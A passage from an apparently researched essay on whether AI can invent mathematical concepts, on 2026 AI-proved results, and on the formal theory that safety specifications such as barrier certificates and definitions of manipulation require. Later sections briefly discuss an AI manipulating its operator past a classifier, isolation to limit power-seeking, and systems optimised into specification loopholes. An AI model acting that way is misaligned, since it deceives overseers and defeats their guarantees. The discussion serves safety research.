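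Gangloff's results suggest that the form of a definition is little evidence of its worth. Mathlib's contributors list 2,735 of its 43,306 human-written definitions as main ones. The features that worked well for theorems ranked a main definition above another one only 60.9 per cent of the time, and the language model did so 54.9 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Later use was a better guide, at 67.7 per cent. With the weights learned from theorems, the score fell to 52.2 per cent, so learning to recognize good theorems hardly helps a program recognize good definitions.

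Gangloff also took 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most used two years later. A definition's form added nothing to the prediction once its existing usage was included. These tests used a language model from 2024, and a newer one might judge definitions better. The features were also designed for theorems. Still, the later history of Mathlib gave a better signal than anything in the definition itself, and a newly invented concept has no such history.

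*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* considers what could replace this missing reward. A robot learning a maze can get a reward each time it reaches somewhere new, but in mathematics almost every new place is worthless. One alternative is to choose a natural class of problems, such as solving equations, and reward a system for getting better at them. Ideals would do well on this test because, for example, they explain which primes have the form x² + 5y².

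Training on such a reward would be slow, because the system would have to develop a theory at length before trying it on the problems. It would also be hard to tell which definitions had helped, because a strong prover can succeed with a poor definition, as Ilin and Nugent's agent showed. The choice of problems also limits the result, since a concept that opened up a different subject would receive no reward.

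A program can also learn from problems it has already solved. The one in *Peano* (2022) looks for proof strategies, or tactics, that would have helped with many of them, and keeps these for reuse. *Peano* leaves learning a library of useful results, alongside strategies, as a later goal. It also notes that mathematicians often need only one example, and illustrates this with a proof by Erdős.

The Ramsey number R(s) is the smallest n such that, however the lines between n points are coloured red or blue, some s of the points have lines of only one colour between them. To show that R(s) is large, Erdős coloured each line at random. The chance that a given set of s points has lines of only one colour is then 2^(1 − s(s−1)/2). If this chance multiplied by the number of sets of s points is below 1, at least one colouring has no single-coloured set, so R(s) > n, although the proof doesn't describe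 that colouring.

Mathematicians recognized this as a general way to prove that something exists. They now call it the probabilistic method and use it throughout combinatorics. A program that accepted an idea only after many past problems had justified it would have missed this one at the start. Gangloff suggests that a system could instead keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it later makes possible.

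### What the laboratories' results contain

Companies have announced many new mathematical results in 2026, and these give AI systems their best opportunity so far to introduce concepts. In early August, OpenAI published its model Astra's solutions to ten problems, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs containing no `sorry`. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments and the company's staff with helping to write the manuscripts and formalize the proofs.

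A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The published results fall into 372 families, about one for every eleven problems, and each family may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

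About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depended on human readers, who soon found mistakes. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of mathematics are difficult for the model.

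The table lists some of the year's best-known claims. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describe most of the later ones.

| Problem | Announced in 2026 by | Claimed answer | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI, May | Counterexample | Mathematicians checked and explained it |
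| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI, September | Solution of one case | Lean proof, which differs from the written one |
| Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI, 6 October | Proof | Unconfirmed at release |
| Kakeya conjecture, all dimensions | OpenAI, 26 October | Proof | Released for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI, 26 October | Disproof | Released for experts to study |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI, 26 October | Proof | Withheld while five physicists examine it |
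| Riemann Hypothesis | Anthropic, November | Proof | Lean FRO checked it |

In every row, people had stated the question and defined its terms before the AI system began. The Yang–Mills problem comes closest to requiring new theory, because solving it means determining whether a framework that physicists already use has a sound mathematical basis. Even there, the solver has to construct something that fits a description people wrote. OpenAI's proof runs to 1,147 pages, and only the committee can say what new ideas it contains.

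The October manuscripts also include a result that shows how much a proof can achieve within an old framework. It is a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, ζ, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The error in the prime number theorem would then be at most a constant times x^(7/8)·(log x)², far smaller than the bound x · exp(−c√(log x)) that Gauss formalized. Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." The Riemann Hypothesis, which Anthropic says Claude proved the following month, would reduce the 7/8 to 1/2. Both statements use concepts that Riemann already had in 1859.

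Several mathematicians suggested that OpenAI's model had posed some of the October problems itself, Infobae reports. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. Choosing good questions takes part of the judgement needed to build theory, but a system can still ask them entirely in existing terms, as Erdős did about unit distances.

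It is too early to tell whether other mathematicians will adopt any definition from these manuscripts. At the end of November, they had been public for less than two months, and much of the attention had gone to whether the proofs were right.

### The dispute over new ideas

In August, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers found Astra's ten results extraordinarily impressive but argued that the famous AI results were counterexamples rather than theorems, and that one of those was not really a counterexample either, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He expected this assessment to become outdated quickly. He has said that AI went this year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports.

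AI systems can evidently prove general statements that people had failed to prove for decades, as well as find counterexamples. The checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is one example, and the proofs of the Kakeya and Unique Games conjectures are two more if they hold up.

A separate criticism is that the systems reach their results with known ideas. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in May that they were still mostly "rehashing" techniques from the literature. Schneier on Security divides the AI results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The unit distance result fits both descriptions, since Gangloff notes that its ingredients from number theory turned out to be in the literature already.

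The best evidence against this criticism comes from an experiment by Gowers himself. He gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open problems in number theory, and in under two hours the model significantly improved a known bound. He described his own mathematical contribution as zero. One of the junior researchers involved called the model's main idea "completely original", according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*. This is one person's judgement of one idea, but the researcher knew the problem well, which makes it hard to maintain that these systems only recombine what they have read.

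An original step in a proof is a much smaller achievement than a concept that organizes a subject. Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge, although his employer had an incentive to claim the opposite. His remark does not cover the October results, which came from a different model. Thomas Bloom, who tracks AI solutions to Erdős's problems, told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had not done anything interesting in category theory. That field studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, and much of the work is finding the right definitions, so it is one of the places where mathematicians would expect to notice if AI systems were already good at inventing concepts.

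In November 2025 Axiom Math (2025), the company behind Axiom Prover, argued that language models are good at remixing existing knowledge but won't discover "the next Galois theory". The argument is about how the models learn, and the only evidence for it so far is that nobody has seen them make such a discovery. This is a weak basis for a prediction, given how much provers improved during 2026. Good definitions are hard to reward, which is a better reason to expect slower progress on concepts than on proofs, because much of the progress in proving has relied on automatic checking.

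Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, objects to counting results at all. He regards human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its residue. By this standard, a definition that only agents used would not be a contribution, even if it shortened many proofs. Someone who wants a library for agents to build on could reasonably disagree.

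On either view, someone has to find the useful ideas in what the models have written, which can be hard. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the OpenAI manuscript on one of his favourite problems, Infobae reports. For the Navier–Stokes result, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments, so a reader looking for the main idea has to work through two proofs. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results. A concept worth keeping might first be identified there, in a form that its eventual users would barely recognize. Kummer's ideal numbers, for example, were recast in Dedekind's theory of ideals, published in 1871, about 25 years after Kummer introduced them.

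## What theory safety specifications need, and how much of it AI can supply

To prove that an AI system is safe, someone has to describe formally what the system does to the world and which outcomes count as safe. Mathlib already has the theory for some of these descriptions. For others the theory exists only in books, and for a few, people have not agreed on the concepts.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

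*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general plan for such proofs. The plan combines a safety specification, a world model that should include people's uncertainty about the system's surroundings, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

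They argue that testing alone is too weak for dangerous systems, because testers can miss failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day.

Each part can be weaker or stronger. A world model might be an opaque simulator trained on data, a causal model that experts have audited, or a model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The verifier might run a few informal tests or produce a proof short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a proven upper limit on the chance of failure among the strongest guarantees.

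All three parts can require library theory. A world model written in Lean needs definitions of the objects in it, such as random processes. The specification may need definitions of time, probability or causation. The verifier needs theorems showing that a condition someone can check implies a fact about everything the system might do. Some useful specifications need little of this theory. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens.

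### A guarantee in discrete time

Suppose x is a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive to one side and negative to the other. At each step a controller halves this distance, and wind adds a random amount w:

x′ = 0.5x + w.

Whatever has happened before, w has mean 0 and variance 0.01. The vehicle starts at x = 0.2 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2. The specification allows at most a 6 per cent chance of becoming unsafe within 20 steps.

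The proof uses a barrier certificate. This is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe, and rises only slowly on average. Here B(x) = x²/4 works. Averaging over the noise gives

E[B(x′)] = (0.25x² + 0.01)/4 = B(x)/4 + 0.0025,

so the expected value of B rises by at most 0.0025 per step. It starts at 0.01, so after 20 steps it is at most 0.01 + 20 × 0.0025 = 0.06.

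This limits the average of B at the end, but the vehicle could leave the lane at step 7 and be back by step 20. To cover every step, define

M_t = B(x_t) + 0.0025(20 − t).

The second term falls by 0.0025 at each step, which cancels the largest possible expected rise in B. M is therefore a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never above its present value. If the process stops when the vehicle first becomes unsafe, or at step 20 if it never does, the expected value of M at that moment is at most its starting value, 0.06. M is never negative, and it is at least 1 if the vehicle is unsafe, so the chance that the vehicle becomes unsafe within 20 steps is at most 0.06.

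Mathlib has a theorem for each step, though its names sometimes change between versions.

| Step in the proof | Mathlib theorem |
|---|---|
| Treat x_t as known when averaging over w | `condExp_mul_of_stronglyMeasurable_left` |
| Replace averages of w and w² given the past by 0 and 0.01 | `condExp_indep_eq` |
| Conclude from the one-step inequality that M is a supermartingale | `supermartingale_nat` |
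| Compare M at the stopping time with M at the start | `Submartingale.expected_stoppedValue_mono`, applied to −M |
| Turn the expected value into a probability | `mul_meas_ge_le_integral_of_nonneg` |

Engineers have used this method for years, and a computer can often find B. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes a search with sum-of-squares programs and applies them to a new type of certificate with looser conditions. The computer looks for a polynomial B for which each condition reduces to a sum of squares, which can't be negative. In the vehicle example, 0.0025 minus the expected rise in B equals 3x²/16. The search can happen outside Lean, which then has to check only the result.

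The 6 per cent bound holds for every kind of noise with this mean and variance. If w follows a normal distribution, the chance of leaving the lane is below 10⁻⁶⁰. If instead the air is usually still, but one step in 441 on average brings a gust that pushes the vehicle 2.1 metres to one side or the other, the variance is still 0.01 and the chance is about 4.4 per cent. The theorem is true in both cases, so the engineer can learn which risk the passengers face only by observing the wind.

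### The same guarantee in continuous time

Real vehicles move continuously. A continuous version of the example is

dX = −X dt + 0.1 dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. Over a short time dt, X moves towards zero by X dt and receives a random push with variance 0.01 dt. The expected rate of change of B comes from an operator called the generator:

LB(x) = −x·B′(x) + ½·0.01·B″(x) = −x²/2 + 0.0025.

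This is again at most 0.0025, so the chance of reaching |X| = 2 by time 20 is again at most 6 per cent. The calculation is short, but it rests on much more theory:

- the existence of Brownian motion with continuous paths;
- the stochastic integral, which gives a meaning to dW;
- a theorem that the equation has a solution with continuous paths;
- Itô's formula, which describes how B(X) changes and produces the generator;
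- a version of the stopping argument for continuous time.

People built the first of these. In *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) found that Mathlib had a good foundation in measure theory but lacked, for example, normal distributions in several dimensions. Two of them wrote a blueprint and the key definitions, then invited volunteers to claim tasks. They postponed proving that Brownian motion is a martingale and that it has the strong Markov property, which lets a proof restart the process at a random time. In December 2025 they were still moving their code into Mathlib. The proof assistant Isabelle already had two of the main theorems they needed, but a construction of Brownian motion in it was unfinished.

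Coelho built the next layer with AI help and reported it in June in *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026). He believes it is the first formal construction of the Itô integral, the standard stochastic integral, in any proof assistant. It took about 7,900 lines and built on the Brownian motion project. His version of Itô's formula required the function to have bounded derivatives, which ruled out x² and with it the barrier function in this example.

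By November he had removed that restriction. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) describes a library of 158,000 lines whose version of Itô's formula covers every twice continuously differentiable function of a process like X. The library also has a theorem about solutions of stochastic equations. For the equation above, the theorem gives a solution with actual paths only for times below 1, but the specification runs to time 20. Over longer times, the theorem identifies the solution only up to differences that don't affect averages, so two versions could differ on whether X ever reached 2.

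This example avoids the problem because its noise is additive, so ordinary calculus solves the equation along each path, and Itô's formula then applies. Lean also has versions of the remaining step, a maximal inequality for continuous time. Judging from the list of theorems, a complete proof therefore looks feasible today, but nobody has reported one. A system whose noise depends on its state would generally need the missing theorem about paths.

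Describing most vehicles also takes more than one number, such as a position and a speed. The library has a product rule for two processes driven by the same Brownian motion, but no proof of the general two-dimensional Itô formula. It also assumes, rather than constructs, processes with random jumps, which an engineer might use to model a sudden brake failure.

Coelho lists such gaps, classing 20 of the 804 results in the library's catalogue as narrower than their names suggest. In eleven of these, the definition already includes the desired conclusion, and the theorem only extracts it. Benchmark problems can also assume missing theory. Coelho notes that 336 of the 450 graduate problems on stochastic processes in StochBench include required properties as hypotheses.

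### AI-built theory in the fields that specifications use

Coelho used Claude Code throughout. A separate automated pipeline produced only four catalogue entries, which he reviewed and refined by hand. Other people also contributed, including Robert Martin, whose two developments make up about a sixth of the code. The library is strong evidence of what people can build with an AI assistant, but it doesn't show that the assistant could have planned it alone.

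The probability textbook project had a clearer division of labour. Kenneth Shum, who wrote the book, had AI systems translate its definitions, theorems and proofs, then checked the meaning of the formal statements himself. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* reports a core of 81 definitions and 127 theorems, with examples and problems still to complete. Mathlib already covered much of the material, but the project added the classical Riemann–Stieltjes integral, which Mathlib lacked. An AI agent also found a counterexample to one of the book's theorems, which omitted an assumption made elsewhere in the text.

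The table compares the AI-built work that comes closest to what safety specifications need, including three projects described earlier.

| Project | Theory | What people supplied | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho | Stochastic calculus and finance | Direction, review and some large contributions | 766 of 804 catalogued results proved in full |
| *From Lecture Notes to Lean* | Probability | The textbook and checks of each statement's meaning | Unfinished |
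| Garg | Probability shared by research papers | Choice of papers, with no human check of the shared code | Over 76,000 lines |
| Rammal and colleagues | High-dimensional statistics | A course text and occasional general advice | 89 per cent of targets |
| Meek and colleagues | Numerical solution of differential equations | A textbook and standing rules | 48 per cent of statements proved |

Statistics and learning theory matter because they connect test results to later behaviour. Under Hoeffding's inequality, an engineer needs about 18,400 independent tests to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. Lean can now express a good deal of this field, and *From Lecture Notes to Lean* cites a formalization of statistical learning theory from February 2026. But the estimated failure rate holds later only if conditions stay the same after testing. Dalrymple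 and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

Formal work on control theory is more scattered across provers. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a car changes from cruising to emergency braking. KeYmaera X, the best-known prover for such systems, uses its own logic, so its proofs add nothing directly to Mathlib. Isabelle has a verified solver for ordinary differential equations. The closest large AI-built work is the numerical analysis project in the table, but it covers approximation rather than control.

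Neural-network verification mostly takes place in specialised solvers outside proof assistants. Suppose the vehicle in the example instead moves by x′ = x + u + w, where a neural network chooses the correction u. A network with two simple units can compute u = −½max(x, 0) + ½max(−x, 0), which equals −x/2 and gives the original system. A trained network would only approximate this. If a solver proves that the network's output is always within e of −x/2 while the vehicle is in its lane, then the expected rise in B is at most 0.0025 + e²/3 per step. With e = 0.01, the bound on the probability of leaving the lane grows from 6 to about 6.07 per cent.

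The solver therefore has to prove only that e is at most 0.01, and the probability theory doesn't depend on the network's internals. To join the two results in Lean, someone still has to define the network as a function and account for the rounding in computer arithmetic. Larger networks make the solver's task far harder but don't change the library theory.

### A specification without a definition

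Before anyone can prove that an AI system meets the specification "the operator is not manipulated", where the operator is the person supervising the system, they need to define manipulation formally. There is no agreed definition to formalize, and the obvious candidates fail on simple cases.

One candidate is that the system never tells the operator anything false. This permits threats, flattery and a careful selection of true facts. Another forbids any large difference between the operator's decision and the one they would have made had the system stayed silent. This would also forbid an honest warning that changes the operator's mind. A third requires that the operator would still agree after learning everything relevant and thinking it over. That comes closer to the ordinary meaning, but someone would have to define "relevant" and model how a particular person would think.

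Lean could express any of these once the world model included the operator. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with "harm". There are formal proposals for defining it, but people disagree about borderline cases. Whether advice harms someone can also depend on many facts about that person's life. Requiring only that the system not believe its advice is harmful doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody can yet reliably determine what an opaque model believes.

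Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications that use a neural network to recognise a concept nobody can define. A formal rule could then forbid any exchange that the network classifies as manipulation. The library would need almost no new theory for this, since the network would determine what counts as manipulation. But the proof would be about the network's classifications, and a capable system might find ways to manipulate people that the network didn't recognise.

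Engineers can sometimes replace a vague rule against manipulation with a stricter one, such as letting the system send the operator only one of four fixed reports. This rule is easy to state and verify, and it would block most kinds of manipulation. However, the system could still choose a misleading report, and the operator would lose any explanation of its reasoning. AI systems don't need to invent a definition of manipulation to help people compare such options. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems propose and criticise specifications, and find cases where two specifications disagree.

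### What ARIA expects from AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a research programme on these problems. Ammann explains two changes to the plan in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, updated in May 2026. AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so it moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for them. ARIA also came to think countries were less likely to agree in time to require proofs before allowing powerful AI to act. The programme now puts more weight on making society resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

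The new plan relies heavily on large numbers of AI agents, which would write models, specifications and proofs much larger than today's while people steer and audit their work. Ammann also expects AI to search for certificates. When a system is too complicated for anyone to write a barrier function by hand, for example, a neural network can learn one, and a small trusted checker can then confirm that it works.

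However, ARIA has so far paid people to design the foundational theory and expects AI to work within it. ARIA wants one formal language for systems that mix continuous motion, discrete switches, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares this language to the relational model Edgar Codd created for databases in 1970. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a call for "individuals and teams" to develop the mathematics, and its *Safeguarded AI* lists groups led by researchers such as Ohad Kammar at Edinburgh, Fabio Zanasi at University College London and Alessandro Abate at Oxford.

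The programme also expects people to remain responsible for what the specifications mean. Ammann argues that as agents take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable. It is due to end in 2027, and its latest call, open until July 2026, asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can verify today, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Much of that work concerns software, which runs in discrete steps and needs little continuous probability.

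### The capability each level seems to need

Nobody has tested one AI system on all three examples, so we can only infer which capabilities each one needs. The discrete example seems to need only a good prover, because people write the short specification, Mathlib has the theory, and the proof is much simpler than many that agents have finished in AutoformBench.

The continuous example needs a system that can formalize known theory and design it for reuse. The Fermat run suggests that agents can formalize theory at this depth. It is less certain that they can design it for reuse, because a safety library would have to serve many different vehicles and machines. Coelho's treatment of stochastic integrals is an example of such design. These integrals make sense only if the quantity being integrated never depends on future noise. He built this requirement into the space of permitted quantities,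 so every limit taken in that space meets it and later proofs needn't check it again. The library also needed tidying, and an audit before the November release removed about sixty parallel developments, including five definitions of the same kind of sum.

Defining manipulation, as in the example, seems to require devising a new concept, which AI systems have yet to show convincingly that they can do. Even that ability might not be enough, because people can accept a definition in algebra if it leads to good theorems, but a definition of manipulation also has to match what people are entitled to object to. A more capable system could propose better definitions and explain their consequences, but it couldn't establish by proving theorems that people should accept them.

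Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that a fairly safe AI could do the library work. It would read only mathematics and computer science, interact only with a theorem prover, and only add formal facts to a library. It would learn little about the outside world, which would limit its ability to seek power. The systems that have since built large libraries are mostly general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, trained on far more than mathematics. Their results show that AI can do much of the work, but not that the isolated system described above could. Isolation would also be a handicap in the third example, because a system with little information about people would struggle to define manipulation.

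### Whether the world model is the real bottleneck

Many critics would say that all this theory addresses the wrong problem, and that even a complete library of stochastic calculus would do little to make advanced AI safer. They would argue that a proof about a vehicle is only as reliable as its model of the wind, and that nobody has an accurate model of an economy or a human mind.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. An AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. And every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

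The first reply works in simple cases, but it can weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose the model of the vehicle has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step. Over 20 steps, the chance that the model is wrong at least once can reach 18 per cent. Adding the 6 per cent from the barrier proof gives a bound of 24 per cent, three quarters of which comes from possible errors in the model. More theorems about supermartingales wouldn't reduce that part.

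The second reply is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. An AI system could also make accurate predictions in a form that people can't read or audit. The third reply is correct, but it doesn't establish that a formal model is accurate enough to be worth building.

Theory can still help with imperfect models, because it lets engineers assume less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours when nobody can assign probabilities to them. If a passenger in the vehicle example can grab the wheel at every step and shift the vehicle by up to 0.1 metres in the worst direction, the formula for the neural network's error still applies, with e = 0.1, and the bound becomes about 12.7 per cent. Engineers need only a limit on how far the passenger can shift the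 vehicle, not a psychological model of the passenger. ARIA's theory work aims to make this kind of reasoning possible for much larger systems. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that act mainly by influencing people and institutions, where such limits are hard to find.

### Why a wrong definition costs more here

A wrong definition in pure mathematics usually wastes time. In safety, people may rely on a proof when they decide to let a system act, so a wrong definition can cause harm before anyone runs into a problem with it in another proof.

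The following definitions both look like formal versions of "the vehicle becomes unsafe within 20 steps".

```lean
def HitsUnsafe {Ω : Type} (x : ℕ → Ω → ℝ) : Set Ω :=
  {ω | ∃ t ≤ 20, 2 ≤ |x t ω|}

def EndsUnsafe {Ω : Type} (x : ℕ → Ω → ℝ) : Set Ω :=
  {ω | 2 ≤ |x 20 ω|}
```

The first guarantee covers every step up to the twentieth, and the second covers only the twentieth. The same barrier function gives a bound of 6 per cent for the first and about 0.33 per cent for the second. An engineer might choose the second for its lower bound, even though a vehicle that crashed at step 7 wouldn't necessarily count as a failure under it.

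Optimisation makes such gaps more dangerous. When developers select or train a system to meet a specification, they push it towards whatever the specification allows, including cases its author overlooked. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. This problem doesn't arise for a theorem about modular curves, because the curves don't change in response to the definition.

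Lean's treatment of undefined quantities can also let an unsafe system meet its specification. Lean requires every function to return a value, so its integral returns 0 when the true integral doesn't exist. Suppose a system can have an accident that causes damage of 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. The expected damage is infinite, but Lean's ordinary integral gives 0, so the system would meet a specification that expected damage be at most 1. The probability textbook project had a milder form of this problem. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* reports that an early definition of variance compiled without requiring the relevant averages to exist, and that the project later added the condition.

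A guarantee can also be empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Coelho's library once contained a theorem that prices in a step-by-step market model approach those of a continuous one. It assumed that the model allowed no risk-free profit for any number of steps n, including n = 0, where this was impossible, so the theorem applied to no market. It had passed every automatic check, and an earlier version of his paper had presented it as fully verified, before someone found the error by reading the statement. In a safety proof, an assumption that no real system can meet would let a developer "prove" anything about the system.

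Coelho repaired the theorem by requiring at least one step and proving that suitable markets exist. Anyone writing a safety specification can likewise prove that some system meets the assumptions and that a plainly dangerous system fails the specification. For the vehicle, the dangerous example could be a path that leaves the lane at step 7 and returns, which would reveal the flaw in `EndsUnsafe`. For manipulation, people would first have to agree on which cases to test.
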